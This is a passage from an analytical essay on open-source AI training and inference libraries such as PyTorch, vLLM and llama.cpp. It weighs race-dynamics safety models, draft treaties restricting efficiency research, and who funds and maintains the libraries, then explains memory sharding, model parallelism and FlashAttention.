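To apply the model to months, suppose that complete safety takes *T* months longer than no safety at all, and that the leader is *L* months ahead. The gap Δ is then *L*/*T*, and the chance of disaster is

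$$\text{risk} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{L}{eT}\right)$$

| Months that complete safety takes | Enmity | Risk with a six-month lead | Risk with a five-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 0% | 17% |
| 12 | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0% | 17% |

In Bostrom's example, the control work takes six months, so a six-month lead is just long enough, and losing one month leaves the leader short. If the work takes only four months, losing a month makes no difference. If it takes twelve months and the teams are bitter rivals, the leader was already skipping some of it and now skips more. If the teams are half as hostile, a six-month lead is enough even for twelve months of work, because the second team would rather let a careful leader win than risk a disaster by racing.

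These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI built with no precautions always causes a disaster and that the first powerful AI settles the contest. The percentages also depend on each team knowing its rivals' capabilities. In a version where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if that exceeds 1. The size of the lead then has no effect on safety, because nobody knows who is leading. Real developers are somewhere between these two cases, since they can test each other's released models but not the ones still in training.

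The example also requires safety work to come at the end. A developer that did the same work earlier, alongside the rest of the project and without slowing it, would not need a lead to have time for it. Bostrom is concerned about any safety work that cannot begin until the AI is nearly finished.

Free libraries can shrink the leading developer's lead even if they speed up every developer equally. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to reach some capability and the follower needs 30. If the libraries make both of them 20% faster, they arrive after 20 and 25 months, and the lead falls from six months to five. But if safety work also goes 20% faster, the leader can do six months' worth of it in five, so it can still fit the same amount into its lead. The risk rises only if the libraries speed up safety work less than they speed up everything else.

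The libraries seem likely to speed up capability research more than safety work, though the difference may be small. Bostrom expects safety research to gain less from extra openness because safety researchers would share most of their work anyway. Better libraries do speed up experiments on models, which make up much of safety research, but they do little to shorten the time people need to interpret the results, agree on what is safe enough or pass a law. How much the libraries have shortened followers' lags has to be measured and cannot be derived from the model.

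Sharing could also make the race less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues list shared technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust between rivals. In their formula, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.83 would cancel the loss of the sixth month. But companies that have shared PyTorch for years still compete fiercely, so it would be unwise to count on this.

Bostrom adds that openness may do little harm while dangerous AI is still far off, because whatever developers share early will have spread by the final stage anyway. This is less reassuring than it was in 2017 because, according to Barnett, AI companies are now racing to automate AI research.

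### Capability as a side effect of safety work

Safety researchers can contribute to the problem without meaning to, because their work can also make models more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call these effects "capabilities externalities" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. One of their examples is training a model on people's preferences, which can make it better behaved but also tends to make it more capable, because people prefer cleverer models. They would like researchers to report both effects and to show that safety has improved relative to capability. They consider capability's effect on safety mixed and do not claim that capability is bad in itself.

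This problem is acute for work on shared libraries. If a safety group makes vLLM 10% faster for its own experiments, every other user gets the same speedup. If safety research accounts for 2% of vLLM's use, 98% of the saved computing goes to other work. It is also hard to separate features that serve safety from those that serve capability. The PyTorch Foundation advertises vLLM's support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training. Developers use this technique to make models refuse dangerous requests, but also to make them more helpful and so easier to sell.

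One objection is that safety researchers also depend on the libraries, because they have to run models to test them for dangerous behaviour or study how they work internally. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a version of this objection, that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study them. They answer that the rest of the field will advance them anyway, and that safety researchers can use the results when they arrive.

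That answer is persuasive for the parts of an inference engine that large companies already want to improve. It doesn't apply to tools that mainly safety researchers need, such as a convenient way to record a model's internal activity while the engine is running, because nobody else has much reason to build them.

### Treaty drafts that would restrict efficiency research

Few writers apply these arguments to the libraries. Bostrom discusses source code as one of several kinds of openness. Pilz and colleagues treat efficiency as a general trend and don't ask whether particular maintainers should slow down. The closest thing to a case against the libraries is in draft treaties to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Most of these drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit where Barnett works, so they aren't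 several independent judgements.

The broadest wording is in *Article VIII* of a draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would restrict improvements to the methods for creating frontier models if they raised "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", as well as training methods designed for consumer hardware. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban, and nobody could fund, publish or host the banned research. Read literally, the restriction would cover a faster attention kernel for frontier training. If the international body banned such work, sites could not host the code.

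MIRI's narrower draft from November 2025, the *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict new training methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to build superintelligence. A kernel that saved 10% would presumably be allowed. MIRI defends the restriction by arguing that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling threefold each year, so the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must watch would have to fall just as fast, until ordinary home computers became dangerous.

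Under this draft treaty, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries would have to move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. They would also ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s would take about a year to do that many operations at 20% utilisation, and about six months at 40%. Libraries that doubled utilisation in this way would let a small hidden cluster reach the limit in half the time, although the limit itself would not change.

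A treaty could respond to better software without banning it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines "algorithmic improvement" to include anything that reduces the computing, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI. Much of the work on training libraries would fit that definition, but the treaty would let it continue. Governments would meet at least once a year to review the limits on training and lower them as methods improved. The burden would fall on the organisations that train large models rather than on the libraries' maintainers.

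In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt would need controls on both chips and research, but does not try to settle which research to restrict. The paper gives only a few examples, one of which is decentralised training, which spreads a run over many separate sites and so makes it harder for inspectors to find. On that reasoning, code that lets scattered chips train a model together is more worrying than code that makes a single data centre 10% more efficient. All of these proposals concern a world that has agreed to stop, so they give much less reason for one maintainer to stop while everybody else carries on.

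### Concentration of power

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously would still rather have the libraries open, because they fear what a small group could do with powerful AI that nobody else has. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to build general AI and decide its values. Bostrom agrees that openness makes one developer less likely to keep the benefits for itself. He quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

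MIRI's *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* replies that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company builds superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. This is a reasonable defence of halting everybody, but it does not support restricting the libraries while the race continues, because that would hurt the largest companies least.

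However, free software spreads power unevenly. Bostrom points out that it makes computing power count for more, and people who are already rich or powerful can buy more of that. He also doubts that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check. If their developers all started from the same code, the AIs might share a flaw, as the inference engines with the ShadowMQ fault did.

The case for openness is stronger for inference than for frontier training. Hardly anyone can afford 10,000 GPUs, with or without free software, but many universities, newspapers and small companies can afford the few GPUs needed to run an open-weight model. A free inference engine lets them use AI that no single company can withdraw or alter. How much this protects them depends on how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones.

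## The case that chip makers and cloud firms already pay

People do most of the work on the main shared libraries as part of a paid job, usually at a company that expects to earn the money back by selling something else. Users then pay for the software indirectly, through the price of chips and rented computing. If this fully describes how the libraries are funded, a charity that funds more work on vLLM may only save Nvidia or Amazon the expense, and a boycott by safety-minded programmers would hardly slow the work.

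### How free software sells chips

Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. Suppose a chip maker sells 100,000 chips a year at a profit of $10,000 each. It spends $3 million making a free inference engine run well on them, and sales rise by 1%. The extra 1,000 chips bring in $10 million in profit, so the company gains $7 million overall. If it instead charged $100 per chip for the engine and lost 2% of its buyers as a result, it would collect $9.8 million in fees but lose $20 million in chip profit. The same reasoning applies to cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour.

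Faster software does not always sell more chips, because each customer then needs fewer of them for the same work. Let *S* be the speedup and *ε* the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which people's use of AI grows when its cost falls by 1%. If chips are the only cost and their price stays the same, then

$$\frac{\text{chips sold after}}{\text{chips sold before}} = S^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

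If software makes chips 1.2 times as fast, chip sales rise by about 10% when the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and fall by about 9% when it is 0.5. Nvidia publishes a lot of free code that makes its chips faster, which suggests that it expects demand to grow enough to increase chip sales.

For a chip maker, paying to make its chips work with open-source libraries is a safer investment than paying for faster code, because few AI developers will buy a chip that PyTorch can't use. Code that makes one company's chip faster than its rivals' also wins customers, even if total demand doesn't grow. So if chip makers fund these libraries because better software helps sell chips, they will probably pay mainly for code that serves their own chips.

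Companies seldom give this reason in public. When the PyTorch Foundation (2025) took in vLLM and DeepSpeed, it published statements of support from AMD, Arm, Huawei, Intel and Nvidia, among others. The companies praised openness, neutrality and innovation, and none mentioned selling chips. According to *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024), publicity for this kind of generosity often obscures the commercial incentives behind it, so records of who does the work are better evidence of why companies contribute.

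### Who writes PyTorch

PyTorch has unusually good records. For *Igniting Innovation* (2025), Yue and Nagle collected the full contribution history of PyTorch's 73 code repositories. They matched contributors to employers using email addresses and GitHub profiles, and checked by hand everyone with more than 100 commits (a commit is one recorded set of changes to the code).

Between April 2020 and September 2023, Meta's employees made 52,851 commits, Nvidia's made 4,028, and those of Quansight, a data-science company, made 3,703. Yue and Nagle list the 25 companies with the most contributors, and they classify nine of these as chip makers, including Google and IBM. The nine made 7,873 commits in total, about 15% as many as Meta. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud companies on the list, together made less than 5% as many as Meta.

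For most of PyTorch's history, the main payer was Meta, a social-media company that sold neither chips nor cloud computing. Meta runs its own products on PyTorch, so it resembles the billion-dollar user that pays for an improvement no matter who else benefits. Yue and Nagle add that Meta's leaders have cited control over the technology's future as a reason for the investment. Volunteers did little of the work. Nearly half of the 4,138 contributors had no identifiable employer, but most of those made only one commit.

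Osborne and colleagues found a similar division of labour in PyTorch before 2022, in Google's TensorFlow and in Transformers, a library from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. In each, the host company made about 80% of the commits that came from companies, and outside companies made the rest. The researchers also interviewed ten company developers to learn why rivals cooperate. Some of the collaboration was strategic, some was contractual, with one company paying another for development, and the rest had little to do with strategy. The work ranged from tuning the software for particular chips to fixing ordinary bugs.

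Outside companies took a risk by contributing, because the host could change the project's licence or direction without their consent. Their main protection was that anyone may "fork" open code, which means copying it and developing it separately, so a host that wants to keep its contributors has some reason to please them.

### What changed when Meta gave up control

Yue and Nagle expected the risk to discourage chip makers most. A chip maker has to write code that connects its chip to PyTorch, and that code loses its value if the host later drops support. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which a company invests less if somebody else can later deprive it of the return. An application developer is less exposed because it relies on commands that are the same for every user.

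In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) lists the first board members as AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. All except Meta sell chips or rent out computing.

Yue and Nagle compared the two years before this change with the six months in which a few companies knew of it and the year that followed. Their regression results imply these average numbers of people making at least one commit in a month:

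| Contributors | Two years before | Transition | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 170 | 222 | 174 |
| Chip makers | 26 | 48 | 53 |
| Other companies | 36 | 37 | 32 |
| Universities and people with no known employer | 78 | 89 | 96 |

The number of active contributors from chip makers doubled after the handover. Yue and Nagle report an increase of 47%, largely because they divide by the level after the handover instead of the level before it. Nvidia, which had already been contributing for years, was the only chip maker that did not increase its contributions. Other companies, including the cloud providers, did not contribute more.

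Meta's participation rose before the handover, peaked during the transition, and then fell sharply as experienced Meta contributors left the project. Neutral control brought in new sponsors but gave Meta less reason to stay involved. Total participation rose only from about 310 people a month to about 355, much less than the foundation's publicity would suggest.

ChatGPT appeared soon after PyTorch's handover, so a general rush into AI might explain the chip makers' interest. Yue and Nagle checked TensorFlow, which Google still controlled, and found no comparable increase, so that explanation is unlikely. But chip makers may also have been following customers who were switching from TensorFlow to PyTorch, and the comparison can't easily separate that from the effect of the change of control.

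### What a seat on the board buys

Meta gave up less control than its announcement implied. Yue and Nagle note that in July 2024 only Meta employees could still approve changes to PyTorch's main code, because Meta ran its own products directly from it. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, amended in January 2026, also keeps the governing board out of technical decisions. The board approves the budget, looks after the trademarks and can replace PyTorch's lead maintainer if four-fifths of its members agree.

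Platinum members each pay $350,000 a year and appoint one board member. Gold members each pay $150,000 and get one board seat for every three members. Silver members each pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on size, and get one seat for every ten members, up to three seats. All members must also pay to join the Linux Foundation.

Neutral ownership doesn't stop one company from dominating a project. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier research that found IBM dominated the Eclipse Foundation's projects long after giving up formal control. In OpenStack, a set of cloud-computing programs under another foundation, 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits.

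Dues are a small part of what PyTorch costs. The PyTorch Foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026) reports 33 member organisations, which would contribute $11.6 million a year if all of them paid the top rate. If the 174 Meta employees in the table each spent a third of their time on PyTorch, at an assumed $500,000 a year per engineer, their work alone would cost $29 million a year. The foundation says that member companies, including Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, also supply machines and engineers for testing, and that it could not sustain the testing without such help.

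### Founders, employers and money

Most of the other libraries also depend on wages, although several of them started in universities.

| Project | Origin | Who maintains it now | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta, 2016 | Meta, chip makers and others, under the PyTorch Foundation | Wages, dues and donated test machines |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia, 2019 | Nvidia | Nvidia's own budget |
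| DeepSpeed | Microsoft, 2020 | A team led by Olatunji Ruwase, with Huawei among the contributors, under the PyTorch Foundation | Wages and dues |
| Ray | University of California, Berkeley | Anyscale and others, under the PyTorch Foundation | Venture capital, through Anyscale |
| Triton (a language for writing kernels) | Philippe Tillet at Harvard, then OpenAI | OpenAI and chip makers | Wages |
| FlashAttention | Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford, 2022 | University and company researchers | Research funding and wages |
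| FlashInfer | University of Washington and partners | University researchers and Nvidia | Research funding and wages |
| vLLM | Woosuk Kwon, Zhuohan Li and colleagues at Berkeley, 2023 | Inferact, Red Hat, Meta, Nvidia and others, under the PyTorch Foundation | Grants and gifts, then $150 million for Inferact |
| SGLang | Ying Sheng, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues at LMSYS, 2023 | RadixArk and developers at many other companies | Grants, then $100 million for RadixArk |
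| llama.cpp | Georgi Gerganov, 2023 | Hugging Face and others | Start-up funding, then Hugging Face |

The cost of kernel libraries is the hardest to estimate, because few people write them and their employers don't publish how much staff time goes into shared code.

### Start-ups built around inference engines

vLLM had many sponsors before it had a company. In July 2024 vLLM (2024) listed Berkeley, Anyscale, Amazon, Databricks, IBM, Snowflake and others as its maintainers. The project also began to move to a foundation so that no one party could control it, and promised that its licence and trademark would stay open.

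Venture capitalists funded some of the early work with grants and donations. Ant Open Source's *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (2025) reports that the investment firm a16z gave a grant to vLLM's Kwon and Li in August 2023, and later gave one to SGLang's Sheng and Zheng. ZhenFund, another investment firm, donated to vLLM in 2024. Both firms later invested in Inferact, a start-up founded by vLLM's creators and main maintainers. Inferact raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $800 million, according to Cooley's *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026).

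SGLang followed the same path in May 2026, when Sheng and Banghua Zhu, who had worked at xAI and Nvidia, launched RadixArk with $100 million at a valuation of $400 million. The investors included AMD, Nvidia's venture-capital arm and the chip designer MediaTek, while the chief executives of Intel and Broadcom invested personally. Chip makers thus support inference engines with money as well as engineers' time.

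For a start-up, the complement to a free engine is a paid service. RadixArk plans to sell managed systems for training and running models, and a popular free engine brings it customers. This also gives it a reason to reserve some improvements for paying customers. Inferact can't change vLLM's licence or take its trademark, because the PyTorch Foundation controls both. SGLang has looser ties to the foundation, which lists it as an "ecosystem" project and lets it govern itself. Anyone could still copy the published code of either engine and keep developing it, but a copy without the original maintainers would soon fall behind.

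So far, the investors' money has coincided with a great deal of shared work. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports that vLLM merged 1,918 commits in June 2026. The PyTorch Foundation reports 4,415 for PyTorch in that whole quarter. vLLM's August release contained 584 commits from 270 contributors, and the next, *v0.29.0*, contained 594 from 277, of whom 91 were new.

Luu, who works for Inferact, also thanks 60 people for their help with vLLM's testing system and lists them by employer. Fifteen work for Red Hat, which sells software and support to businesses. Inferact, Meta and Nvidia each employ seven, Google six, and AMD and Intel four each, while only two people are independent. Partner organisations lend the project test machines worth millions of dollars a year, so it can test each change on far more kinds of chip than it could afford to own.

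There is some evidence that sponsors will pay for dull work that helps everyone. In May 2026 vLLM published a version that failed on some Nvidia systems and ran slowly on others, because the project had no routine test of whole models on that hardware. Within weeks the team had built one, which now checks speed and accuracy every night. But sponsorship also influences what the team tests. The nightly runs cover two Nvidia chips and two from AMD, so users of other makes have less assurance that a new version will be as fast or as accurate as the last.

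Ant Open Source, which belongs to the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group, estimates that in 2025 about 33% of vLLM's contributors and 52% of SGLang's were based in China. These figures count people rather than the amount of code each wrote, and a programmer in China may work for an American company. Still, they make it hard to describe either engine as an American gift to Chinese developers. About 30% of SGLang's code contributors, 194 people, had also contributed code to vLLM.

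### Who maintains llama.cpp

llama.cpp is a harder test of the complement argument, because it began as one programmer's effort to run models without expensive Nvidia chips. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied all 7,681 changes that its maintainers merged between March 2023 and March 2026. They used the names of the changed files to tell which part of the program each change affected.

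The study matched authors to employers by first checking whether each person belonged to the project's own GitHub organisation. It then looked for a company email address and, failing that, a company named in the person's GitHub profile. The rest were recorded as unknown, and conflicting signals were settled by hand.

Individuals made about 65% of the merged changes in the earliest quarters but only about 30% by 2026. Companies and the project's core team made up the difference. Volunteers may have done as much work as before, since their share would still fall if companies did more. The actual fall in share may be larger than these figures show, because the matching probably counts a volunteer from 2023 who has since joined the core team as a core member throughout, which would understate the early share of individuals.

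Hardware attracted the most sustained work. Lee and colleagues counted roughly 800 changes to the code for Nvidia's chips, 420 for Apple's, 280 for Intel's and 130 for Huawei's, regardless of who made them. Nvidia's engineers made a minority of the changes to the Nvidia code, and that code's most active author was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who worked on it in a personal capacity. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads mostly added thin layers that translate Nvidia's commands into their own, which let them benefit from other people's work on the Nvidia code.

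Nvidia could leave the code for its own chips to others because so many users already had those chips and wanted them to run faster. It worked instead on llama.cpp's support for Vulkan, an open standard that works on many makes of GPU. Nvidia's share of the Vulkan changes grew from almost nothing before late 2024 to about half by 2026. One of them added a feature that only Nvidia's hardware and drivers support, and another contributor asked whether a version for every make could follow. This fits the prediction that chip makers pay for code that favours their own chips. Nvidia's reliance on others also shows that a company that profits from the software may pay nothing when somebody else will do the work.

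Companies that release open-weight models took even more advantage of this. They gain when people can run their models, yet across 69 model families the median number of changes by the model's owner was zero. Owners did 6.7% of the work of supporting their models, while the core team did 34.4% and people with no known employer did 30.2%. Lee and colleagues propose requiring developers of large open models to supply tested code for running them on at least one kind of non-Nvidia chip. They also propose that governments pay for maintenance.

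Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, in 2023 with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, but it had no clear business model. In February 2026 he and the core llama.cpp team became full-time employees of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading open-weight models. llama.cpp kept its permissive licence. Hugging Face's investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, so chip makers and cloud companies now support the project indirectly.

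Lee and colleagues warn that this could make Hugging Face's conventions hard for anyone else to avoid. The company already hosts the models, and its engineers helped write the code that converts them for llama.cpp and downloads them from its site. The risk is real, but the project may otherwise have had no full-time maintainers. One of the most widely used engines also went three years without a secure source of income, which counts against the view that companies already pay.

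### When a leader gains from weaker software

The complement argument assumes that a sponsor wants the free product to be good. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes a case in which a company might not. In the paper's economic model, a company that has built a language model decides whether to release it. If it does, outsiders improve the model and the company can use those improvements in its own products, while keeping the model closed lets it charge other companies for access.

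A company with a small lead over the best open model may do well to release its own model openly, since it could not charge much for it anyway. A company with a large lead could charge more, so it has more to lose by releasing. Habibi's data on past releases fit this pattern. Each additional ten points of lead over the best open model, on a 100-point benchmark, was associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the chance of release. A company with a large lead may also gain from making the open ecosystem less efficient, because this slows the open models that compete with its own, but the data do not show that any company has tried to do this.

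Habibi writes about models, but the same motive could apply to libraries. A company that sells access to a leading closed model, and runs it on private software, loses customers when vLLM makes open-weight models cheaper to run. It could keep its own engineers' improvements private, hire maintainers away or lobby for restrictions on open releases. It could not stop chip makers from supporting these libraries, because they want as many customers as possible and prefer not to depend on a few very large ones. Some companies have both motives. Google sells access to closed models, but it also makes chips and rents out computing, and six of its employees are on Luu's list.

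### What sponsors have no reason to count

A sponsor, like a user, has no commercial reason to count effects on third parties. The chip maker that spent $3 million to make $10 million would still gain $7 million even if the faster engine caused $50 million of expected harm to strangers.

Sponsors therefore pay much of the cost of producing the libraries, but they don't put a price on the effects of using them. Their income depends on how much computing people buy, whatever they buy it for. This favours faster AI development, and *Inferact Launched* (Mo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) states that part of the company's mission is to "accelerate AI progress by making inference cheaper and faster". People who think AI is advancing too quickly would consider that harmful, but Inferact's investors can expect to profit from it.

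The foundations don't correct for this, because their boards mainly represent the companies that pay. An approved non-profit can join the PyTorch Foundation for free, but at most it would share one board seat with all the other non-profits, and the board does not make technical decisions.

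## How much computing training libraries save

Sponsored training libraries save computing by fitting large models onto chips that would otherwise have too little memory, keeping those chips supplied with data, and limiting the time lost to broken hardware. Published speed-ups range from a few per cent to a factor of ten, partly because researchers measured them against very different baselines.

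### Fitting a model into memory

A model takes up far more memory during training than afterwards. Many developers adjust the parameters with an optimiser called Adam, which stores a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the bytes that each parameter needs when the model computes in 16-bit numbers and the optimiser in 32-bit ones:

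$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weight}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{gradient}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{32-bit weight}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{average gradient}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{average square}} = 16$$

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 GB, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 GB.

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text, and the GPUs then average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Extra GPUs make training faster, but each still needs to store all 1,120 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft removed this duplication with ZeRO, a method that gives each GPU only a share, or shard, of the stored numbers. ZeRO became part of Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. It has three stages, and PyTorch offers its own version of the third, called FSDP (fully sharded data parallel). With *N*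 parameters and *D* GPUs, the memory needed is as follows.

| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Bytes per GPU | 70 billion parameters on 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16*N* | 1,120 GB |
| Optimiser's numbers (stage 1) | 4*N* + 12*N*/*D* | 287 GB |
| Gradients as well (stage 2) | 2*N* + 14*N*/*D* | 148 GB |
| Weights as well (stage 3, FSDP) | 16*N*/*D* | 8.75 GB |

Only full sharding fits this model onto 80 GB chips without some other way of splitting it. The remaining memory holds activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps for calculating gradients. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters need 24 GB, while its activations need 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them later cuts the 60 GB to 8 GB but increases computation by about a third. Sharding can therefore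 save computation as well as memory, because the memory it frees lets a developer keep more activations and recompute fewer.

The drawback of full sharding is more traffic between GPUs. Each GPU has to collect every layer's weights from the others just before using them, once in the forward pass and again when calculating gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the traffic at three numbers per parameter in each training step, compared with two for ordinary data parallelism. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 420 GB instead of 280 GB. If each GPU has a 400-gigabit network link and sends everything over it, the exchange takes 8.4 seconds instead of 5.6.

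The GPU can compute while the data moves, so the extra traffic may add no time. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, a GPU would need about 8,000 tokens to stay busy for those 8.4 seconds. That makes a batch of about a million tokens on 128 GPUs, which is a normal size, but 80 million on 10,000 GPUs. A model learns less from each token when batches are very large, so full sharding on its own suits medium-sized runs better than the largest ones.

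*ZeRO* reported a tenfold speed-up, but over a weak baseline. The paper compared its system with Megatron-LM when Megatron-LM had to split individual layers across separate machines, which it did badly. In one test with 40 billion parameters, Megatron-LM ran at under 5% of the chips' peak. ZeRO reached 38 trillion operations a second per GPU, about 30% of peak, on a model with 100 billion parameters. Hardly anyone would have paid for a long run at 5%, so ZeRO's main benefit was to make training models of that size practical. It also saved labour, because researchers could train a model with 13 billion parameters without rewriting it to run in pieces, whereas PyTorch's ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory at 1.4 billion.

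### Splitting the model as well as the data

Larger runs combine sharding with methods that divide the model's computation or the text itself.

| Method | What each chip gets | What the chips exchange | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, several times per layer | Needs very fast links |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | The output of the last of those layers | Chips wait while the pipeline fills and empties |
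| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's experts | Tokens on their way to and from their experts | Popular experts hold up the rest |
| Context parallelism | Part of a long text | Attention data about the other parts | Traffic grows with the length of the text |

Tensor parallelism needs the most communication, since in Megatron-LM's design the chips must combine their results twice per layer going forward and twice more for the gradients. Developers usually keep it inside one machine, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data and works well between machines, but the later chips have nothing to do until the earlier ones finish. The usual remedy is to cut each batch into *m* small pieces and feed them in one after another. With *p* groups of layers, the idle share of the time in a simple pipeline is

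$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With 16 groups and 64 pieces, the chips are idle 19% of the time. Using more pieces would reduce this idle time, until each piece became too small to keep a chip busy.

*TorchTitan* (2024), which describes PyTorch's library for large training runs, gives a rough idea of when each method becomes worthwhile. Full sharding is often enough for up to 512 GPUs. Beyond that, collecting weights takes longer as the number of GPUs grows, so tensor parallelism across the eight or so chips in a machine helps. Above about 4,000 GPUs, developers need pipeline parallelism too.

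In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a test that combined three methods to train a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs. They split each layer over eight GPUs and the sequence of layers into 16 groups, so one copy of the model took up 128 GPUs. They ran 128 copies side by side. Each GPU held 2 billion parameters, which would take 32 GB of memory. Sharding the optimiser's data across the copies reduces that to about 8 GB.

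A library supplies these methods but doesn't choose the best combination. Wan and colleagues warn that settings chosen in small tests often work poorly at full scale, and their engineers kept adjusting those settings while the model trained. A newcomer who downloads the same library may benefit much less from it.

### DeepSeek's 2025 releases

In February 2025 DeepSeek published several of the tools behind its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips, so it had a strong incentive to reduce communication between them.

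DeepEP handles expert parallelism by sending each token to the chips that hold its experts and bringing the results back. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) cites it among earlier work on moving data between GPUs. DualPipe is a schedule for pipeline parallelism that feeds pieces of a batch in from both ends of the pipeline at once and overlaps one piece's communication with another's arithmetic, but it requires each chip to hold two sets of layers. DeepGEMM is a set of kernels for multiplying tables of 8-bit numbers. The H800 can multiply these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers but with less precision, so the kernels scale small blocks of numbers separately to keep rounding errors down.

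The computing that each of these saves is hard to estimate because DeepSeek designed the model, the schedule and the kernels to work together. A developer whose chips have faster links gains less from DualPipe, and one whose model has no separate experts gains nothing from DeepEP. But the releases gave outsiders working code for a kind of training that few companies had managed at that scale.

### Attention without the full matrix

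FlashAttention saves time by moving less data within a single chip. In attention, the model compares each token's query vector with the other tokens' key vectors to get a table of scores. It then turns each row into weights that add up to one (softmax) and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries, or 134 MB in 16-bit numbers. A layer with 64 attention heads, each with its own table, would produce 8.6 GB of scores.

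Older software wrote the table of attention scores to the GPU's main memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote out the resulting weights and read those back too. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the GPU spent most of its time on these transfers instead of on arithmetic. Each processor on an A100 also has 192 KB of its own memory, which is about ten times as fast but much too small for the table. FlashAttention therefore loads a small block of keys and values at a time, finishes all the work on that block in the fast memory, and never stores the full table.

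The difficulty is that softmax seems to need a whole row at once, since each weight depends on the sum of all of them. The kernel gets round this by keeping three running totals for each query: the highest score so far, *m*; the sum of the exponentials, *ℓ*; and the weighted sum of the values, *o*. When a new block arrives with scores *s*ⱼ and values *v*ⱼ, the kernel updates them:

$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

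The factor *e*^(*m*−*m*′) corrects the old totals whenever a higher score appears. After the last block, *o* divided by *ℓ* equals the older method's result, apart from rounding. The kernel recomputes the scores to calculate gradients instead of storing them. In Dao and colleagues' test on an A100, the kernel did 13% more arithmetic but cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

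The gain for a complete training run was smaller and depended heavily on which software it was measured against. Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in 2.7 days. That was 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, which was built for convenience and took 9.5 days, and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM, which was built for speed and took 4.7. They also trained BERT, an older language model that reads short texts, 15% faster than Nvidia's record-setting code did.

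### Four versions of FlashAttention

Each new generation of chips has required a substantial rewrite.

| Version | Year of paper | Chip | Share of the chip's peak in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2022 | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | B200 | up to 71% |

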